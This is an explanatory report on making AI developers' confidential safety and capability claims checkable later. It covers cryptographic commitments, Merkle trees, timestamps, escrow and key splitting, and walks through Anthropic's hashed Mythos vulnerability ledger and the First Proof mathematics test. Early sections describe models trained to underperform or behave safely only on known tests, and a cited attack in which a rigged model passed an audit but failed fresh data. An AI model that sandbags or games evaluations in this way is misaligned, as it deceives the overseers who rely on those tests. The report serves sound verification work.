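# Making AI developers' confidential capability and safety claims checkable later

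## What it takes to check a confidential claim later

Before releasing a model, AI developers run evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do or how it behaves, and they publish some of the results. Some evaluations test for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a pathogen or breaking into a computer network. A developer that reports one of these results often keeps the questions, the model's answers and the scoring confidential, so outsiders cannot check the claim when it is published. They may be able to check it later, once publishing the records is no longer dangerous or a court has ordered the developer to hand them over, but that depends on what the developer did at the start. Cryptographers, lawyers and regulators have each developed ways to prepare for such a check, and people working in medicine and arms control faced the same problem long before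 AI developers did.

A hypothetical developer announces that its new model scored 37.4% on a test of knowledge useful for making biological weapons. The company's own policy calls for stricter safeguards at 50%. It withholds the test, so readers have only its word for the score. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists self-reported evaluations among its possible building blocks but rates them as giving "very little confidence" on their own.

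The company may have good reasons for its silence. Questions about pathogens, published with the correct answers, could serve as a usable manual. A hacking evaluation can find unrepaired flaws in real software, and publishing the results would reveal them to attackers. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

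Commercial secrecy is harder for outsiders to judge, because a developer with legitimate worries looks much the same from outside as one evading scrutiny. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) accept that developers have justifiable worries about exposing trade secrets, personal information and systems open to misuse, but warn that these worries can also give a developer a motive to evade scrutiny.

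Publication can also spoil the test itself. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains why test content should be kept even from the developer. A company that knows the tasks could train its model to underperform on them, or to behave safely only on them. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) acted as a dishonest company that had seen the audit data in advance. They built a model that passed the audit with over 99% accuracy but scored under 30% on fresh data of the same kind.

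This secrecy harms outsiders. On December 2, 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use, but did not say which cryptography was affected. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, objects that the experts who could have explained the matter stayed quiet while the public guessed. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets. Brundage and colleagues write that people who cannot check claims tend over time to trust or reject them blindly, and that developers who cannot see whether their rivals are cutting corners have more reason to cut their own.

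### Five questions to put to any such claim

1. Was the claim fixed? There has to be a record that the developer cannot quietly rewrite. "37.4% on version 2 of the test, without internet access" can go into such a record. "Comfortably below our threshold" leaves the company free to decide afterwards what it meant.
2. When? A result that the company sealed before release carries more weight than one it sealed after an accident, when it already knew what it would have liked to have said.
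3. Was anything left out? The company may have tested six versions of the model and reported the best-behaved one. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for reporting evaluations, asks directly whether the evaluator ran the test on earlier versions and did not report it.
4. Is it true? Someone can fix a false number as firmly as a correct one.
5. Who can force it open? If only the developer can release the evidence, it will be tempted to release evidence that flatters it and sit on the rest.

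The December 5 statement does badly on most of these, perhaps unavoidably. It names no algorithm, so many different findings would fit its wording. Anthropic and OpenAI deliberately withheld the exact timelines and named no date or event after which the methods will be published. The claim does better on truth, because the US government received the findings and referred to them in its own announcement. The companies could have published a short string of characters that revealed nothing but would let them prove, years later, exactly what they knew that day.

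### Hashes and commitments

That string is a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any length into 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the hash to an unknown file, or to find two files that share a hash.

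A commitment uses a hash to fix a document without showing it. The formula is

c = H(salt, message)

where H is the hash function, the message is the document, and the salt is a string of random bits. Our invented developer would go through it like this:

1. It writes the message: the model version, the test version, the conditions and the score.
2. It draws a fresh random salt of 256 bits.
3. It computes c and publishes it, keeping the message and the salt private.
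4. When the time comes, it publishes both. Anyone can put them through the same hash function and see whether the result matches c.

Cryptographers call the last step opening the commitment. A useful commitment is both hiding, meaning it reveals nothing about the message, and binding, meaning nobody can open it to a different message (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*).

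The hash function makes the commitment binding. To cheat, the company would need two messages, one containing 37.4% and the other 61.0%, with salts that make both hash to the same c. The best general method of finding such a pair for a 256-bit hash takes around 2^128 attempts, far more than all the computers in the world could make.

Hiding the claim depends on the salt. If a company publishes the plain hash of the sentence "The model scored 37.4%" without a salt, a rival can recover the score by hashing every possible version of the sentence and looking for the match. A score with one decimal place can take only 1,001 values, from 0.0 to 100.0, and an ordinary laptop computes millions of these hashes a second, so the search finishes almost instantly. A four-digit salt would raise the number of combinations to about ten million, which would still take only seconds. A 256-bit salt has about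 10^77 possible values, too many to guess even for a rival who knows the exact wording of the sentence.

Longer messages are also unsafe if they are predictable. In November 2026 Charles Hoskinson, one of the cryptographers whom Anthropic had briefed on an unpublished result, posted a hash of the paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *Now It Can Be Told* that Michael DeBono then recovered the title with the help of two AI models, "basically just by guessing every plausible thing it could be". The title had 16 words, most of them technical. Language models are good at producing plausible titles, so a message that would have seemed unguessable in 2020 may now be guessable. Hashing the title together with a random salt would have defeated the attack.

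*Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that make forecasts, uses the scheme properly. Each system hashes together the round number, its predictions and a 256-bit salt, and submits only the hash. When it later reveals the predictions and the salt, a program on a public blockchain recomputes the hash. The round number ties the commitment to one set of questions, so a forecaster cannot pass off an old commitment as a new one.

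If the company commits only to the sentence with the score, opening the commitment later proves only that the company once wrote that sentence. To check whether the score was right, outsiders need the questions, the model's full answers, the scoring rules and a fingerprint of the model, so the company has to include all of that in the message it hashes at the start. Anthropic has published hashes of this sort for reports of software flaws that its Mythos model found.

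A check also depends on when the developer commits to its model. In the attack by Luck and colleagues, the cryptography correctly guaranteed that the audited model was the model in use, but the dishonest company still succeeded because it saw the audit data before committing to a model. The researchers judged six of the nine published auditing schemes they examined to be at least partly vulnerable to the same attack. They propose testing on data independent of the model and of everything that went into its training. In practice, the developer should commit to the model before it sees the test questions, if it sees them at all.

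### Revealing one record out of many

A real evaluation produces thousands of records, and the developer may be able to release some of them years before others. A Merkle tree, which the computer scientist Ralph Merkle devised in the late 1970s, lets the developer publish a single hash against which anyone can later check each released record without seeing the rest. An ordinary hash of all the records together can be checked only by someone who has all of them, and publishing a separate hash for every record is clumsy.

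Suppose there are eight records. The developer hashes each one with its own salt to get h1 to h8. It then hashes these in pairs, h1 with h2, h3 with h4 and so on, to get four hashes. It hashes those in pairs to get two, then hashes the two together to get one. It publishes only this final hash, called the root.

To reveal record 3 later, the developer hands over the record, its salt and three other hashes: h4, the hash that covers records 1 and 2, and the hash that covers records 5 to 8. A checker computes h3 from the record and its salt, combines it with h4, then combines the result with the hash for records 1 and 2, and finally with the hash for records 5 to 8. If the result equals the published root, record 3 was in the tree when the root was published. The checker learns nothing about the other seven records. Each doubling of the number of records adds only one hash to the proof, so 20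 hashes are enough for a million records. Each record needs its own salt, because revealing one record would expose a shared salt, and outsiders could then guess at the contents of the other records as they did with the score.

A Merkle tree also fixes the position of each record. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) treats this as a defining property of "vector commitments", the wider family to which Merkle trees belong. A developer that commits to a log of test runs in date order therefore cannot later swap Tuesday's failure with Friday's success.

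Outsiders get the most from such a tree when they choose which records to open. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking that a hired company trained a model as agreed, uses this approach. The company posts its Merkle commitments before a random draw decides which stretches of the training the checkers will examine. If 50 out of 1,000 committed records are false and an auditor opens 60 at random, the chance of hitting at least one false record is about 96%. This works only if the auditor can recognise a false record on sight. The draw also covers only what the developer put into the tree, so it cannot reveal a test run that was never recorded. A tree also doesn't stop a developer from making many separate commitments and opening only those that turned out well, which is known as selective opening.

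### Dating a commitment

A company can write any date it likes on its own commitment, so the date has to come from somewhere else. The oldest digital method is to use a timestamp authority. Under RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, the company sends the authority a hash of the document, not the document itself. The authority adds the time, signs the two together and sends the result back. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) builds this into a system for scoring grant applications. The system issues each result in a signed bundle that contains an RFC 3161 timestamp and hashes of the application, the model's full input and its output.

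A timestamp shows that a document existed by a certain moment, but not that it was new. A company could run a test in January, seal the result in June and let readers assume the test took place in June. To rule this out, the company can include in the document something nobody could have known earlier, such as that day's closing share prices. This works for a test plan or a signed statement, but less well for raw results, which the company can copy into a newer file.

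The reader also has to trust the authority and its digital signature. A corrupt authority can backdate a timestamp, and so can anyone who breaks the signature algorithm. The December 2026 announcements by Anthropic and OpenAI make that second risk less remote, although neither company has said whether the weaknesses affect the algorithms that timestamp services use. Hash functions look safer, because both companies say their findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, and one of those standards, the signature scheme SLH-DSA, relies entirely on ordinary hash functions.

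A transparency log reduces the need to trust any single party. It is a public list that people can add entries to but nobody can remove entries from unnoticed. Web browsers have relied on such logs since the 2010s to catch fraudulent website certificates. The operator keeps all the entries in one Merkle tree and regularly publishes its root. Anyone who has entered a commitment can demand a short proof that it is in the tree. Anyone who has kept an old root can demand a proof that the old entries are unchanged and that new ones were added only at the end. An operator that deleted or backdated an entry could not produce that second proof.

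The log's operator could still try to show one list to the public and another to a regulator, so independent observers need to compare the roots they have received. With enough observers, the date of an entry becomes very hard to dispute, even for someone who distrusts both the developer and the operator. A log can also help with omissions, but only if a rule requires developers to enter every evaluation before the results are known. Without that rule, a developer can choose which evaluations to enter.

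### Who holds the file

None of this helps unless the file is released. With a bare hash, only the developer has the document and the salt, so it fully controls whether anyone can check the claim. If it refuses to open the commitment or has lost the salt, the public is left with 64 meaningless characters. The same thing happens, without any bad intent, if the company goes bankrupt or deletes its old records. *OVIG* has to assume outright that the company keeps the underlying evidence available, because the commitment cannot recover a missing file.

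In escrow, the developer deposits the document, or the key to an encrypted copy, with a trustee, and the two agree on what will trigger its release, such as a set date, an accident or a court order. Escrow works best together with a published hash. The trustee ensures that there is a file to release, and the hash lets anyone confirm that it is the one the developer sealed. Someone should check the contents when the deposit arrives, because a trustee that stores an encrypted file unread may discover years later that the file contains nothing meaningful.

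A single trustee is also a single point of failure. Thieves can steal the key from it, governments can pressure it, and it may give in to the developer that pays its fees. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split the key among n trustees so that any k of them can rebuild it and any smaller group learns nothing about it.

School geometry is enough to split a key so that any two of three trustees can recover it. If the key is 7, the developer picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line y = 7 + 4x. The trustees receive one point each, at (1, 11), (2, 15) and (3, 19). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One trustee alone can't find the key, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. To require three trustees out of five, the developer uses a parabola, which takes three points to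 determine, and higher thresholds use curves of higher degree. Real systems use very large numbers and modular arithmetic, which wraps around like a clock, so that a single point doesn't narrow down the possible keys.

A higher k makes it harder to open the file early but increases the risk that it can never be opened. With three out of five, any three trustees who conspire can open the file early, and any three who refuse or have lost their shares can keep it shut for good. If all five depend on the developer for money, dividing the shares among them achieves little. Trustees with opposed interests, such as a regulator, a university, a rival company and an insurer, would be less likely to conspire, although they might find it harder to agree that it is time to open the file.

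Some claims can be checked without opening the file. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) uses secure enclaves for this, and Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) reports on zero-knowledge proofs. Both methods still start from a commitment.

### Older than computers

In 1610 Galileo circulated a 37-letter anagram to secure priority for a discovery about Saturn while he continued to observe the planet. The solution was a Latin sentence stating that he had seen the highest planet to be threefold. He had seen Saturn's rings and mistaken them for companions. Kepler rearranged the letters into a greeting to two moons of Mars. Modern cryptographers would say that the anagram hid its message fairly well but bound Galileo only weakly to one claim, since the same letters could spell out more than one discovery. Robert Hooke also used an anagram in 1676 for his law of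 springs, printing its 14 letters in alphabetical order and publishing the solution two years later.

The application to AI came much later, in a report by Brundage and colleagues that grew out of an April 2019 workshop in San Francisco for researchers from companies, universities and civil society. They defined verifiable claims as statements that are precise enough to be proved false and whose likelihood of being true can be assessed with evidence and arguments. They conceded that some important claims cannot be verified at all. Their ten recommendations included outside auditors with privileged access to private information, and audit trails, which they compared to aircraft flight recorders, but none mentions sealing a result by hash or placing it in escrow. By 2026 the idea had reached reporting templates. *Evaluation Cards* covers whether a report carries any verifiable cryptographic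 commitment, with the hash of a registered but unpublished test plan as its example.

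## Anthropic's hashed vulnerability reports

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected partners, because it was unusually good at attacking software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, a technical post from the same day, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used programs, including every major operating system and web browser. Over 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, so the researchers withheld the details. They admitted that this made some of their claims hard to verify, and published hashes of 15 of the withheld files so readers could check them later.

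In each test, the researchers put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet, asked the model to find a security vulnerability, and left it to read the code and run the program. Another copy of the model then judged whether each reported flaw was real and worth attention. Human contractors checked the most serious findings before Anthropic reported them to the software's maintainers.

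The figure of thousands was partly an extrapolation. The contractors had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. The researchers reasoned that if this rate held for the rest, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones. The 198 were probably not a random sample, because the contractors received the most serious-looking findings first.

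Security researchers have a custom for such findings, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the maintainers privately, gives them a fixed time to repair it, and then publishes. Without a deadline, a maintainer could leave the flaw secret and unrepaired for years. Anthropic's policy in April gave maintainers 90 days. After a patch became available, the company would generally wait 45 days before publishing full technical details, to give users time to install the patch.

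### Fifteen sealed files

The 15 files are seven written reports and eight proofs of concept, which are programs or files that demonstrate a flaw.

| What the flaw affects | Reports | Proofs of concept |
|---|---|---|
| Operating systems (an ordinary user gains full control) | 3 | 3 |
| Cryptography libraries | 3 | 0 |
| Web browsers | 0 | 2 |
| Software that runs virtual machines | 0 | 1 |
| Smartphone lock screen | 0 | 1 |
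| Operating system (an outsider can crash it remotely) | 0 | 1 |
| Linux kernel (a logic error) | 1 | 0 |

Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each hash with a link to the file no later than 90 plus 45 days after Anthropic reported the flaw to the affected party. For a flaw reported on the day of the post, the deadline was August 20, 2026, but the post gives no report dates for the 15, and some of the reporting was still under way. For the Linux logic error and two other files, the researchers also made release depend on a repair, for which they gave no date. Outsiders therefore cannot tell when any particular hash became overdue.

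None of the 15 hashes is known to have been opened. On July 17, 2026, the post still listed all 15 without links, and its only recorded edit was an April 9 update to the author list. No opening has come to light since. By December 5, the outer limit had passed for every flaw that Anthropic had reported by July 23.

One of the files should have been easier to release than the others, because the flaw it describes became public on the morning of the post. It reports a critical flaw in a cryptography library that let an attacker bypass certificate checks. Anthropic has since published details of two flaws that come close to this description, one in Botan and the other in wolfSSL, but only the file would show which of them, if either, the researchers meant. If Anthropic sent the maintainers exactly the file it hashed, they can check by hashing their copy and comparing the hashes.

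### Why a hash binds its author

In an appendix, Carlini and colleagues base their commitments on "pre-image resistance", which means that nobody can work backwards from a hash to the file. This is the right property for keeping the reports secret. They add that "for similar reasons" Anthropic could not later reveal a different file with the same hash, but pre-image resistance does not imply this.

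Binding depends on collision resistance, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash. A company that plans to cheat can write both files before it publishes anything, then vary harmless details in each, such as the spacing, to look for two versions with the same hash.

Collisions are much easier to find than pre-images. Anthropic used SHA3-224, which produces 224-bit hashes, so finding a file that matches a given hash takes about 2^224 attempts. Finding any two files that match each other becomes likely after hashing about 2^112 files, because q files form roughly q²/2 pairs, each with a 1 in 2^224 chance of matching.

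That is still about 5 × 10^33 files, which would take a machine computing a billion billion hashes a second about 160 million years. Anthropic is therefore right that it cannot swap its files, although its argument is wrong. The mistake could have mattered with an older hash function. Researchers learned to construct colliding files for MD5 in 2004 and for SHA-1 in 2017, but nobody has found a practical way to work backwards from a hash made by either. A company that used MD5 and reasoned as Anthropic did could still have swapped its files.

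The researchers were more careful about what the files contain. In a footnote they concede that a hash proves nothing about the contents and that the files "could be empty". None of the 15 hashes matches the SHA3-224 hash of an empty file, which begins with 6b4e0342, so the files are not literally empty, but they could still contain text that has nothing to do with vulnerabilities.

### The disclosure ledger

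Readers can learn little about thousands of flaws from fifteen files that Anthropic picked itself. On May 22, Anthropic (2026) launched a public dashboard with a much longer list of hashes, which it calls the disclosure ledger. By then its models had found 23,019 candidate flaws, and the company had reported 1,596 of them to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects, who had patched 97. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a public security mailing list the next day, Coopersmith (2026) counted up to 1,611 entries. He also pointed out that Anthropic calls a flaw "disclosed" when it has told the maintainers, not the public.

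Anthropic (2026) explains how it makes each entry. For every finding it writes a record in JSON, a common text format for labelled data, and hashes the record with SHA-3-512. JSON allows many ways of writing the same data, each with its own hash, so the company fixes one form, with the labels in sorted order and no spaces between the parts. The record contains:

- the finding's identifier, title and type of flaw
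- the project, the exact version of the code and the place in it
- the times at which Anthropic discovered the flaw and created the finding
- the severity ratings from Claude and from an outside security firm
- a description, technical details and steps to reproduce the flaw
- a separate hash of the proof of concept.

Anything Anthropic did not know or chose not to commit appears as "null". Hashing the proof of concept separately is sensible because it lets the company open the record without publishing a working attack. Anyone who later obtains the attack file can still check that it is the original.

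The list includes no salt. A full technical description is hard to guess word for word, so most entries are probably safe. An entry with many null fields is less protected against the kind of guessing that exposed Charles Hoskinson's paper title.

The company reveals each entry in stages:

| Stage | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the maintainers | The hash and a commitment date |
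| After it tells them | Also the status, the severity ratings and the discovery date |
| After the disclosure window closes | Also the identifier, the project and the type of flaw, with a link to a page about the finding |

A reader can check an entry that has reached the last stage in a few minutes:

1. Follow the identifier in the ledger to the page about the finding.
2. Download the JSON record without opening and re-saving it, since an editor may add an invisible character.
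3. Compute the file's SHA-3-512 hash with any standard tool.
4. Compare the result with the hash in the ledger, preferably in a copy that somebody saved before the reveal.

If the hashes match, the record has not changed since Anthropic made the original hash. The reader can then check whether the flaw was real by looking at the patch or the maintainers' own security advisory. These are useful outside evidence because maintainers have no obvious reason to repair a flaw that does not exist. Few confidential claims about AI come with evidence of this kind.

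Some entries never reach the last stage. Anthropic marks an entry as withdrawn if it retracts the finding, if the flaw turns out to be known already, or if someone edits the record, which gives the finding a new hash and a new entry. It marks an entry as a duplicate if it finds that two of its findings describe the same flaw. In both cases the hash stays on the list, but if Anthropic had not yet revealed the finding, outsiders see only the hash and its date, so they can count the withdrawn entries but cannot learn what was wrong with them. This is a mild form of selective opening, since mistakes are more likely than successes to stay sealed.

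A single finding can also be awkward to track. In June the ledger listed a flaw in Ghost, a publishing platform, under an identifier ending in H5T8XKWR. In November the dashboard showed the same public advisory under one ending in 69D8H6RP. Anthropic's rules allow this if, for example, the company had marked the first entry as a duplicate of the second, but a reader who had saved the June entry would have to work out how the two were connected.

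### What "Date committed" means

When Anthropic launched the ledger in May, it said that the ledger allowed a finding's commitment date to be "proved without revealing its content". By November, the company had added a notice to the dashboard explaining that the dates in the "Date committed" column come from its own records and "can be earlier than the date the hash was computed" or first listed (Anthropic, 2026).

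Outsiders therefore have only Anthropic's word for the date. If an entry dated in June first appeared in the August 26 update, the company could have computed its hash on any day up to August 26, and outsiders could not tell. They can establish which public copy of the ledger first contained the hash. The 15 hashes from April are better evidence of timing because they appeared in a widely read post on a known day.

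Commitment dates matter when several people find the same flaw, because a developer that could choose its own dates could claim to have found the flaw first. In at least one case, AISLE, a security startup, had found and fixed a flaw in the OpenSSL library well before Anthropic reported it.

Each update to the dashboard carries a checksum, a hash of all the data behind the page. Two readers who saved the same update can use it to confirm that they saw the same figures. But Anthropic publishes the checksum on its own site and describes no outside timestamp or independent log. Sending each update's checksum to a timestamp authority would give every hash in the ledger a date that does not depend on the company.

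### Missed deadlines

On June 9, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, published the first close look at the ledger, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*. He reported that Anthropic had revealed only 27 findings, all of them fixed. Another ten were past the 90-day deadline and still sealed, and 168 more would reach it within 30 days. Anthropic had not updated the ledger since launching it nearly three weeks earlier.

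Garrity also thought the policy seemed inconsistent. In one place, Anthropic promised to share details after 90 days or after a patch, whichever came first. In another, it said it would generally wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. The two statements can be reconciled if the first concerns a brief notice and the second a complete report, but the policy also allowed 14-day extensions and, in "extenuating circumstances", whatever adjustment Anthropic thought right. Garrity called the ledger a meaningful first step and said the next 30 days would be the real test.

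Those 30 days passed without an update. In August, on the podcast Open Source Security (2026), Garrity and the host asked where the findings were, since they should have been going public by then. Nobody could tell from the hashes, because a sealed entry looks the same whether a maintainer is slow, Anthropic is behind schedule or the finding was a mistake.

Anthropic filled in the missing entries in late summer. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 2,736 entries, 202 of them marked as fixed. After two more updates, the ledger had 7,349 entries by November 2.

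| | May 22 | Early September | November 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger entries | about 1,611 | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Entries marked fixed | 27 | 202 | 217 |
| Entries marked duplicate | – | 2 | about 1,654 |
| Entries withdrawn | – | 245 | 419 |
| Findings reported to maintainers | 1,596 | – | 5,087 |
| Findings patched | 97 | – | 629 |

Anthropic does not say how many entries it has revealed. The closest figure is the 217 entries marked as fixed, about 3% of the ledger, which both VulnCheck and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) report. That is well below the 629 patched findings, probably in part because of the 45-day wait after a patch. For most of the 7,349 entries, the public has only a hash and perhaps a severity rating, although VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026)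 describes them all as "made public".

The number of duplicates rose from two to about 1,654 in two months. Anthropic says many of the findings it had reported turned out to be duplicates of its other findings. It stopped counting them, so the total reported to maintainers was lower in November than in October. The company explained the drop on its site, and the rule against removing hashes kept the size of the correction visible.

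Most of the candidate flaws have no hash. By November 2 the models had produced 37,966 candidates, and the ledger covers only those that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. The disclosure deadline doesn't apply to unreported flaws, because the period begins when the maintainers learn of a flaw. Anthropic says it and its partners have confirmed many more flaws that they haven't yet reported because they lack the capacity.

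On November 16, Anthropic acknowledged in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that it had missed its own deadline for disclosing some high- and critical-severity reports, which were more than 90 days old. It did not say how many. Anthropic gave the maintainers 30 more days, until about December 16, after which it will publish the reports on the dashboard.

In the same announcement, Anthropic shortened its deadlines. For flaws it reports from January 1, 2027, maintainers will have 30 days if the severity is high or critical and 45 days otherwise. The wait between a patch and the full technical details falls from 45 days to 30. Anthropic reasons that a flaw found by one model is increasingly likely to be found by another, so withholding details for a long time no longer keeps it secret. Zorz (2026) notes in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline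 drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that the overdue flaws are already past a deadline three times as long as the new one.

Shorter deadlines would let outsiders check claims sooner if Anthropic kept to them, but nobody can make it do so. Anthropic's policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, lets it adjust deadlines in extenuating circumstances. Maintainers are the only outsiders with some power over the timing, because they have the reports and can publish an advisory whenever they like. But a maintainer who hasn't fixed a flaw has little reason to publicize it.

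### How good Mythos was

By November, outside firms had rated 1,868 of the findings in the ledger, enough to test the extrapolation from April. Anthropic reports that the firms agreed exactly with Claude on 88.0% of them, almost the same share as among the original 198. Agreement was much weaker on the 302 of these findings that Claude had rated critical, the most serious category. The firms agreed on 170 of them, or 56%, and rated the other 132 lower.

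The April estimate of over a thousand more critical flaws was probably too high because it relied on the overall rate of agreement. In all, the firms rated 1,411 of the 1,868 findings as high or critical, which supports the claim that Anthropic's models had found many serious flaws. The claim of "thousands" still depends partly on findings that no outside firm has rated. The November figures also include findings from other Claude models and from seven more months of searching.

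The firms also had a high confirmation rate overall, judging 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they reviewed (94.2%) to be real. But Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without this human review, and warns that they may include false positives. Results from its free scanning service, OSS Scanner, which also skips human review, suggest how much the review matters. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from that service.

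The most thorough outside assessment of Mythos is *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI on June 11, 2026. It treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

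Some sceptics had argued that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal. Epoch AI traces part of this disagreement to an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which some testers had used and which was close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. A confidential claim about "Mythos Preview" could therefore have been true of only one version.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was a large advance in finding flaws. The number of high- and critical-severity flaws that 21 notable organisations published in CVE, the standard public catalogue, was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026), a follow-up for Epoch AI, put the June figure at about 1,300, roughly 3.5 times the highest month before Mythos. Yet Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to use its models, and older models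 might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

The curl project was a harder test because its maintainers had already scanned their code with several AI tools. Mythos found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was very capable at finding flaws but that its predecessors had been too, and that its practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better.

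VulnCheck raises a separate doubt about how much harm the flaws could do. By its count for the first half of the year, more than 23,000 findings from Anthropic's programme had led to 126 published entries and one confirmed attack (Joos, 2026, *AI finds plenty of security flaws*). This is weak evidence that the flaws were minor, because most of them were still secret and the programme's purpose was to prevent attacks.

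Epoch AI reached its conclusions without any of the sealed files, and opening them would not have settled its main uncertainty. An opened report shows that Anthropic knew about a flaw by a certain date, and a patch shows that the flaw was real. Neither shows that Mythos found it without human help, or that an older model would have missed it. The ledger has no fields for the model that found the flaw, the number of attempts or the cost. Anthropic could have covered all three by adding the model's fingerprint and a hash of the complete run log to each record.

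## The First Proof mathematics test and its sealed answers

Anthropic's hashed reports may stay sealed for months or years. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians sealed a set of answers for eight days. Their project, *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), tested whether AI systems could solve research problems in mathematics on their own. The mathematicians set ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had solved all ten, with proofs of roughly five pages or less, but had not put any of the solutions online. On February 5 they published the questions and posted the encrypted answers on the project's website. Anyone could attempt the questions before the mathematicians released the answers, as promised, on February 13.

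Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key can read it. Publishing an encrypted file, rather than only a hash, puts the sealed document itself into circulation, so only the key can go missing. Encryption is weaker at binding the sender to one document, because some common methods let a dishonest sender prepare a single encrypted file that opens to two different documents, depending on which key the sender releases. Dodis, Grubbs and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Message Franking*, used this trick to get an abusive picture past Facebook's reporting system. Publishing a salted hash of the answers next to the encrypted file would prevent such a switch. This weakness hardly mattered for First Proof, because the organisers would have needed both sets of answers ready on February 5, before they had seen any AI solutions.

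Because the answers were sealed, AI systems with full internet access could not look them up, and the organisers could not quietly revise them after seeing what the systems produced.

### What the seal left uncontrolled

Encrypting an answer does not hide copies or near-copies that are already public. In *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, Howlett (2026) reports that such material existed for two of the ten questions. A web archive held a proof sketch for problem 1 from the website of Martin Hairer, one of the organisers. A nearly identical proof for problem 9 already existed.

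The organisers had also shown the questions to Google's and OpenAI's models beforehand, to see how hard they were. They turned off the setting that lets the companies train on users' chats, but Google still kept the chats for three days and OpenAI kept them for 30. Given one attempt per question, the models wrote confident proofs for all ten problems but got only problems 9 and 10 right. Tamara Kolda writes in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* that both systems solved problem 10, which she contributed, with a published technique that they did not cite. She suspected a common source only because the two solutions were so alike, and she had to track it down herself.

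A bigger gap was that the organisers could not check for human help. Under the rules, the AI should not rely on people for any mathematical idea or for help in isolating the core of a problem. But participants ran their own systems at home or at work, unobserved, and the organisers could ask for complete transcripts but not insist on them.

### OpenAI's and Google's attempts

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, announced the company's results on X at 7:43 p.m. Pacific time on February 13, about four hours before the answers came out. The time can be read from the number in the post's address, because X encodes the time of posting there. Pachocki wrote that at least six of the ten solutions (2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) had "a high chance of being correct". OpenAI posted its solutions at midnight, a minute after the organisers' deadline.

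It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI also published a hash of the file that evening. Neither OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) nor press reports of Pachocki's post mention one. A hash would have added little evidence about timing, since nobody could have copied and reworked ten research proofs in one minute. It would have been more useful for telling versions apart, because OpenAI later added an appendix to the document.

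In less than a week, OpenAI lowered its count of proofs that were probably right from six to five. Mathematicians pointed out possible holes in at least one of the proofs within hours, and by February 20 OpenAI had concluded that its proof of problem 2 was wrong. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026) wrongly reports this change as a rise from five to six.

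To keep a dated record of its solutions, Google DeepMind's team used the older method of leaving them with somebody else. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team did not yet have the company's permission to publish, so it emailed the solutions to the organisers at 11:07 p.m. on February 13, 52 minutes before the deadline. The team published them on February 18, and Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the lead organisers, confirmed that they had existed before the deadline. Outsiders have to trust Abouzaid for the date, but he had no evident reason to help Google. The team had mislabelled one file in the email and left out another, a second solution to problem 10, so the email doesn't show when that solution was finished.

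| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answers came out | Public claim of at least six solutions | Solutions emailed to the organisers |
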